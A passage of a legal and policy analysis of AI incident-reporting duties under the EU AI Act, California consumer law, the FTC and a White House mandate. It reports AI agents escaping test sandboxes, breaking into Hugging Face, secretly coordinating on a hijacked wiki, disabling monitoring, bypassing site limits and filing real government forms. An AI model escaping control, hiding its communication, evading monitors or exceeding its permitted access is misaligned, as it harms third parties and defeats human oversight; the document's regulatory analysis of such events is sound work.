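The AI Act calls a company that develops a model its "provider". A model has "systemic risk" if it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 gives providers of these models extra duties: they must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

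These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three weeks earlier.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can now request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The company can also be fined for giving the AI Office incomplete information, so a vague answer carries some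 risk. As a last resort, the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), though the Commission hasn't published the full list. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models.

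The AI Office may not have enough people to read the answers it receives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the campaign group Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

### What a provider must report, and when

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents", along with possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The only deadline in the Article is "without undue delay".

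The Act defines a serious incident elsewhere, in Article 3(49), as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

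The word "indirectly" makes this definition wider than it looks, but near misses still don't count. The Act also leaves "serious" undefined.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets more precise deadlines. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for providers to show they comply with the Act. The table compares its deadlines, as set out in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, with those in Article 73, which sets a separate duty for high-risk systems.

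| Event | Code of practice, for models with systemic risk | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

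A provider that hasn't signed the code must still report without undue delay, but no fixed number of days applies to it.

The code calls for much more detail than California's "short and plain statement". The first report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the provider doesn't know something yet, it can record that and report the rest. It must then send an update every four weeks, and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. The provider must also keep its records for at least five years.

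The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies a little more willing to report, although act legal doubts that the principle will hold in practice.

Under the code, a provider reporting a serious incident must include any connected patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office should therefore eventually hear about near misses that precede a serious incident, but a provider can keep them to itself if no serious incident follows.

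### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to finished AI systems in uses the EU considers risky, such as hiring, lending and medical devices. The provider here is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which is often not the company that trained the underlying model. The provider reports to a national market surveillance authority instead of the AI Office.

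Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the Commission's broad reading of this duty. If an AI system analyses a scan wrongly and a doctor then makes a harmful decision, the provider must still report it. The draft guidance also covers software that discriminates against qualified job applicants, which is almost exactly what happened to Ms Smith in the British government's example.

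After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The draft guidance requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later analysis. The authority can act within seven days, including by ordering a recall. In industries that already have equivalent reporting rules, the draft would require reports under Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights.

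Deployers have duties too. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to inform the provider immediately if it has reason to think a high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Agent Liability EU, a guide for businesses. If Ms Smith had applied for a job in Dublin, her prospective employer would have had to tell the maker of the recruitment tool, and the maker would have had to tell the Irish authorities. Neither duty extends to the foreign company that trained the model on biased records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that both providers and deployers of high-risk systems have reporting duties, while only the provider does for systemic-risk models.

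These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules on high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those on high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so providers are unlikely to have to report under it before those dates. The deployer's duty to inform is one of the postponed rules. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

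For at least another year, frontier developers will have to report serious incidents, but most companies using their models will have no duty under the Act to tell anyone. Yet these companies often see the harm first, as the hospital, bank and recruiter showed. The AI Office's new reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models could help, but its use is voluntary.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

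OpenAI may not have had to report the breach of Hugging Face under a strict reading of Article 3(49). Fischer and Presta point out that the breach did not kill or injure anyone, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably caused no infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

There are good arguments that OpenAI had to report the attack. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and signatories of the code have five days to report serious breaches. OpenAI has signed the whole code. It connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by about 25 July, before the outside investigation had been arranged. Stealing credentials and private code from a company is arguably also serious harm to its property, if "property" includes data.

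The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, which weakens the first of these arguments. The code also can't add a new kind of serious incident to the Act, and if OpenAI challenged a fine, the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide what the definition means.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch count the breach as reportable, but say in their title that the Act mandates incident reporting "if we're lucky". This breach does seem unusually likely to trigger a duty to report. The agents broke into another company's live systems and took things from them, the victim noticed, and the developer had signed a code that mentions cyberattacks. Some of the agents also ran on a model that the public could use.

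The next incident might have none of these features. Suppose an unreleased model escapes its sandbox, spends a week on the open internet, and is caught before it breaks into anything. This would reveal much the same failure of control as the breach. But it would not fit any of the four kinds of harm, and the developer could argue that the Act did not cover the model at all. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May was roughly this kind of event.

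### The German wiki

OpenAI's other report concerns a dormant German-language wiki that its agents took over in the spring of 2026 and used to send messages to one another. They occupied it for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which no existing monitoring at OpenAI or elsewhere had caught.

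OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, months after it took place. Reuters established that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks before they said anything in public. OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning its agents had pursued aims nobody intended. It said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and promised a disclosure framework.

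Later in September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay", because they know neither when it sent the report nor when it first understood what had happened.

It is also unclear which deadline applied, because the code's deadlines depend on the type of harm. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated a measurable harm from the wiki. The takeover could be called a cybersecurity breach, which would give OpenAI five days to report it, but if the wiki let anyone post, the agents may not have broken into anything. An infringement of a fundamental right seems even less likely. The Next Web concludes that there is "no obvious reporting clock" when a model behaves in unintended ways without a concrete consequence.

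A sensible reporting system would cover this incident. Hundreds of agents later used a similar message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, so secret communication between agents looks like a useful warning sign even when the messages do no damage. By filing a report, OpenAI treated the incident as one the AI Office should know about, but another developer could reasonably decide, under the same definition, not to report a similar incident.

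OpenAI has not always filed an incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* covers an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal report. Euractiv describes the law as not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

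"Incident reports are not just a tick-box," Regnier said, adding that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. The Commission's standard for the contents of a report is reasonable, but it doesn't settle when a company must write one.

### Models that never reach the market

The German wiki shows a gap in what counts as an incident. A dispute about which models the Act covers could matter more. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

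The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models rests on three of its definitions. The definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before the provider places them on the market. A "provider" is defined partly by placing a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. Huxiu's analysis concludes from these definitions that the duties in Article 55, including incident reporting, presuppose a release. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

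When the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October, lawyers relied on the research exemption, which in their view puts testing out of the AI Office's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The exemption is meant to spare developers and universities wasteful regulatory paperwork for each of the many experimental models they train but never release.

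Andrš (2026) takes the opposite view in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. She argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act, and that companies cannot assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope".

Parts of the Act's text support her conclusion. Recital 97, in the Act's introductory text, says that the duties should not apply if a company uses its own model only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights aren't affected. This implies that the duties cover some internal use. If a developer uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products or to train their successors, the AI Office could argue that the model is essential to those products. However, a recital can help to interpret the law but can't override it, and a model under test is harder to describe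 as essential to a product than one that engineers use every day.

The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their release and use. Some of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of several models OpenAI sells that are plainly within the Act. The research exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market, so it would be hard to apply to one already on sale. In Anthropic's tests, two of the three models that attacked real organisations were not internal research models. If those two were available in Europe at the time, the exemption could be hard to apply to them too.

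*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that the Commission is considering whether the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. This approach has the advantage of not depending on whether the breach was a "serious incident". It could let the Commission penalise a developer for running a careless test, but it wouldn't oblige other developers to report such tests to the AI Office.

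The exemption assumes that a model can't do much harm to the public before its release. That is a poor assumption for agents that can find stolen passwords on the internet and use them, though it was fair for most software and for the language models of a few years ago, which could only produce text for the person testing them. The exemption also gives companies an incentive to keep their most capable models for internal use, since they may then have fewer duties than a company that sells a weaker model to the public.

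The lawyers who doubt the Act's reach probably have the better reading of the text for a model that is only ever tested. The definitions are part of the law, and courts tend to be wary of large fines that rest on a broad interpretation. The Commission's position looks stronger for released models, and perhaps for unreleased models that do a company's everyday work. The Commission hasn't publicly said whether Article 55 covered the agents on the German wiki.

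### Who decides whether an incident is serious

Even where the Act clearly applies, the AI Office usually has to wait for the developer to report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines why such reporting systems miss incidents. It develops eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten real and structured cases, changing details to see when the result would change.

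They find that a developer can know about a dangerous event but not about the injury that would make it reportable. The developer may notice that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, or that a thief has copied the model's weights, but any harm will happen somewhere else and perhaps months later. A hospital or police force may see the injury without knowing that a model was involved. If reporting is required only after harm occurs, everyone can have a reason not to report.

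This gives the developer a great deal of control. It collects the evidence, decides how hard to look for a link to any harm, and judges whether the harm is "serious". Gomez and colleagues argue that parts of the definition are not practical tests. To apply the category on fundamental rights, a company would have to identify every relevant obligation in EU law, work out what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. A company could easily get this wrong in good faith, or find reasons not to report if it didn't want to.

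Two recent cases show how this discretion works outside the EU. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing an internal investigation. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Neither company necessarily meant to hide anything, but a developer that wants to understand an incident before reporting it will often report late.

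Another problem is that the law treats incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. They rate each image as moderately harmful and the series as severe or catastrophic. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. In that case there is no single event to report. The code lets a provider group similar incidents in one report, but doesn't require it to add up incidents too small to report separately.

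Other rules avoid some of these difficulties. EU law on digital resilience in finance makes companies combine related incidents that have the same cause, and it sets measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or a duration of over 24 hours. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar short list for AI. Loss of control by the developer, theft of a model's weights and help with weapons of mass destruction would always have to be reported. The Hugging Face breach would surely have qualified. For continuous harms such as those among ChatGPT users, the researchers suggest that companies measure the normal rate and report abnormal changes.

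The AI Office can get information that developers don't volunteer. Whistleblowers and companies that build on a model can contact it, a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, and it can demand documents even if no one has filed a report. Except for document demands, these channels require someone outside the AI Office to notice a problem and come forward.

A report doesn't automatically lead to an independent investigation. Under the code, the provider analyses the root cause of its own incident. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, but the Act doesn't require it to. According to GovAI, the EU's rules also don't make developers routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that several campaign groups and members of the European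 Parliament wrote to EU leaders in November. In it, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to check their claims, for example about computing power and test results.

### The Commission's case against the two companies

The Commission maintains that its current powers are enough. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, its head of technology policy, described the rules as perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. It has since used its powers to send formal requests for more, which no British or Californian authority could do.

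According to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Uuk's newsletter, the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The first question is especially useful because it could reveal incidents that a company had decided weren't serious enough to report, and an incomplete answer could lead to a fine.

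On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. If the Commission opens a case, it will have to explain why the Act covers incidents in a developer's own tests, and the companies will have strong reasons to challenge that explanation in court.

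## California v. OpenAI: using general consumer law after the event

California concluded that SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the breach of Hugging Face, but the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, still sued the company over the breach. He filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 under two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither law mentions AI, and both apply to any business.

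The suit followed an investigation that Bonta's office announced in September. The office subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on 30 September. California was the latest to do so, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

### What the state alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and deceive people, removed the safeguards its public models have, and tested them in an environment they could escape. In the weeks before the breach, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

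Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, but it allegedly did not follow its own policies. For example, the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the document that explains how it manages severe risks, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

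OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total is a poor guide to how serious the undisclosed incidents were, since an agent can escape its test environment without damaging anything.

Finally, Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the state, OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

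OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his statement that since July the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. Pusateri also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

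Other developers have certainly had similar incidents. That may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

### What the state must prove

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act or practice. The state can win by proving any one of the three.

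Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Attorney General Bonta used this approach against xAI in January 2026 over Grok's images. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites state laws on sexual images alongside the Unfair Competition Law. Finding another law that OpenAI broke in July may be harder, because hacking offences usually require intent. One possibility is SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

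"Fraudulent" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary fraud cases. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to prove that any customer believed them and lost money. OpenAI could answer that few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker tests unreleased research models. "Unfair" is the vaguest of the three terms, and California's courts have not settled on a single test for it. One common test weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness.

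A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that such an interference exists and that OpenAI's conduct helped cause it. Traditional examples of public nuisances are blocked roads and foul air, but California has also used the law against manufacturers. In 2017 a state appeal court held former makers of lead paint responsible for promoting it for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. This may be why Bonta alleges so often that OpenAI knew about the risks.

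Showing that the public suffered is difficult. Hugging Face is one company, and it found that the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. Bonta therefore relies on possible future harm, arguing that almost any product that uses a computer or the internet might be at risk. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that the state's concerns extend to power grids and hospitals.

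Courts have sometimes treated a danger as a nuisance before it caused harm, such as explosives stored near houses. But they have also worried about stretching nuisance law to cover every social problem. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, refusing to apply nuisance law to the marketing and sale of a legal product. That decision doesn't bind California courts, and OpenAI never sold the main model involved in the breach.

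### The orders and penalties sought

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the alleged nuisance. The state also asks for the return of any money the company obtained improperly, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The size of the penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. But if it counted every misleading statement that reached the public, the total could be far higher. California courts counted misleading communications individually in an earlier case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, and the penalty came to $302 million.

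For a company of OpenAI's size, court orders could matter more than any money it had to pay. A judge could require specific controls on its tests, as a regulator might. The judge would need expert evidence to decide which controls were adequate, and someone would have to check that OpenAI kept to them as its models changed.

The case is at an early stage. On 22 November Bonta repeated the main accusations in a newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December the court had not ruled on any of them.

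### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law against most American companies. On 30 September, the day Bonta served his subpoena, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, Ruberry (2026) calls the inquiry the first major US regulatory action since reports of the incidents.

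The FTC's power comes from a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The word "likely" means the FTC can sometimes act before anyone is hurt, but it must still identify a danger to consumers.

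Consumer law is an awkward fit for the breach of Hugging Face because the direct victim was another technology company. It fits a different incident at OpenAI much better. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in September that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites at least 53 times. The agents took the images from training data, which included material that people had sent to ChatGPT. The FTC could compare these postings with what OpenAI had told its users about privacy, even though the agents were not a consumer product.

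On 14 October the FTC sent both OpenAI and Anthropic a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and that the FTC requested documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify, according to Curi's source. By early December the FTC had not announced charges against either company.

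So the federal government does have some power over frontier developers. The FTC can demand their internal documents and challenge what they tell the public. But it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and it has no power to decide whether an internal test is safe enough to begin.

### What general powers add

Unlike many sector regulators, the state can act under the Unfair Competition Law even if nobody has bought the model, because the law covers how a company does business, including what it says about its tests. The state doesn't have to prove that a model passed a computing threshold or that 50 people might have died. It also avoids much of the argument in Brussels over whether the AI Act covers models that were never released.

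General laws can apply to developers that specialised regulators miss. Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal images, but Bonta could write directly to xAI and demand that it act. Such laws can also bring out information that developers have not published. Xinhua compared the figure of 27 incidents that OpenAI had given the public with the 80 that emerged through a state investigation.

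These laws also cover models after release. In June, before the breach, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under its deceptive practices law, along with public nuisance and other claims (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state wants up to $10,000 per violation and is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Boone writes that those states allege, among other things, that ChatGPT hurt children and gave adults dangerous advice.

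### Why a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a regulator

Bonta's office announced its investigation two months after OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach. Even after serving the subpoena, officials could only wait for documents. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, the day after Bonta served the subpoena. A judge can order changes before a trial, but only if the state first makes a strong enough case.

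Consumer law also depends heavily on what a company has promised. If two developers ran the same dangerous test, the one that had boasted about its safeguards would be easier to sue for deception. Nuisance and unfairness claims don't require a broken promise, but officials must show harm or danger to the public or consumers.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because prosecutors choose whom to sue and tend to choose the company in the news. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, sent questions to more than 30 providers. The eight states that sued in October filed separately, although they coordinated and share lawyers, so several courts may have to decide similar questions about the same company.

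Enforcers' limited technical expertise is a further problem. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI never planned to release the main model. Whether a model has been released matters a great deal under most AI laws. Deutscher reports that the FTC is adding technology staff for its own inquiry.

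Neither investigation creates a regular flow of incident reports. A settlement could do so for the company that signs it. FTC settlements over privacy and data security often last 20 years and require outside assessments, and some require the company to report later incidents. OpenAI might therefore have a reporting duty that its competitors don't.

### Disclosures as evidence

OpenAI supplied some of the evidence against itself. Besides the number it gave Bonta's office, the complaint draws on several public disclosures:

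- In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.
- In November, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.
- In August, the outside investigators whom OpenAI had invited in published their count of the agents involved.

A lawyer at another frontier developer who read the complaint could reasonably advise the company to publish less. Candid technical findings can be especially awkward to publish. For example, OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm before the breach helps engineers, but it also helps anyone arguing that the attack was preventable. California's rules of evidence stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence, but they generally don't protect a report that explains what went wrong.

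OpenAI's conduct fits this concern. It gave the METR investigators a large set of internal records, under an agreement that limited what they could investigate. Bonta says the state got a few dozen redacted messages and some already public material. The two requests were different, and OpenAI may dispute Bonta's description, but companies are bound to be more guarded with officials who can sue them. Deutscher also reports that the FTC is expected to scrutinise METR. If outside investigators have to give their files to the government, developers may show them less.

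Private groups use the same disclosures to sue. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a case that a public interest law nonprofit brought over the breach in September. On 12 November four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on press reports and company documents. Its examples include an agent that tried to hack a university library and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs have a harder task than Bonta because they must show that they lost money or property as a result of the unfair practice.

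The argument for liability is that it makes companies take care before harm occurs. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from California Attorney General Bonta's office, objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". If OpenAI has to pay for the damage its tests do to others, it has a stronger reason to build a better sandbox and prevent the next attack than if it could escape responsibility by publishing an account afterwards.

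Staying silent about an incident can also be riskier than disclosing it. Hugging Face might well have traced the breach to OpenAI without OpenAI's help, and outside researchers did discover the agents on the German wiki. If OpenAI had tried to hide its role in either incident, prosecutors could have added concealment to their case. Some disclosures also help a company under consumer law, since it is harder to accuse a company of misleading people about its tests if it has told them plainly that those tests sometimes go wrong.

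This is a good argument for disclosing incidents with a victim who might trace the attack, but it is much less persuasive for near misses. A developer that finds a secret message board on its own servers can delete it and tell nobody, with little chance that an outsider will find out. If it publishes the discovery, it gives prosecutors and private plaintiffs evidence that it knew its controls were weak. The threat of a lawsuit therefore probably encourages companies to disclose what would have come out anyway, and to keep quiet about many of the early warnings that regulators most need. A safe harbour, a legal promise to waive some or all of the usual penalties for companies that report in good faith, would be most useful for those warnings.

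## Anthropic's visa-form incident and voluntary reporting to the White House

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department, without the protection of a safe harbour, that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications on the department's website. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events, and California's SB 53 requires reports only of incidents far more serious than a few unfinished forms. The White House responded by telling every AI company that reporting was compulsory.

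### What happened and whom Anthropic told

The model had turned to the real form, which is open to the public, when its practice copy failed to load. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a State Department official counted one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August, and said the department's systems were never compromised.

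Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about four months after the first application. It told the State Department within about two weeks, on Thursday 8 October, and by the next day it had also briefed the White House and published a report.

In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company sorts what its models did into four kinds of behaviour:

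- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

The visa applications belong to the second kind. Some of the other cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency but did not publicly name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins during its cyber tests.

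That judgement seems fair for 20 incomplete forms. It is more debatable for a false tip about an unsolved murder that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

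Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This addresses the cause directly, because a broken practice page does no harm if the model can't reach the real one.

### How Anthropic's earlier searches missed things

Anthropic had already searched its records twice that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, which found the three break-ins the company disclosed in July, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, and found in them a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

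Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

A few weeks later the company discovered the visa applications. The two results are consistent, since Anthropic rates the applications as much less severe, but a search for break-ins can easily miss a model filling in a public form. SB 53 wouldn't have required either search. Anthropic decided whether to search, what to look for, and which results were serious enough to publish.

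### The White House's demand

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had recently set up, issued a statement about Anthropic's disclosure. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.) Its leaders wanted companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote, warning that they would not tolerate late notification.

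The task force cited no statute, but referred to its own creation and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. It also didn't define an incident or specify how many hours "immediately" meant, and Curi and colleagues point out that it left the penalties for not reporting unclear. A company that wanted to comply would have had to guess whether to report a model that opened the real visa form and then closed it.

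Within a week the task force held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, a co-chair and the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a reporting process. Hoefer says the planned process would cover breaches, hacks and other incidents. A defence official is a natural recipient for reports of agents attacking government systems, but the Pentagon may not know what to do with a report that a model had been dropping words from medical notes.

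### What the federal practices ask for

The most detailed part of the federal response came on 16 October, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the agencies were thinking especially of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased and had reduced safeguards.

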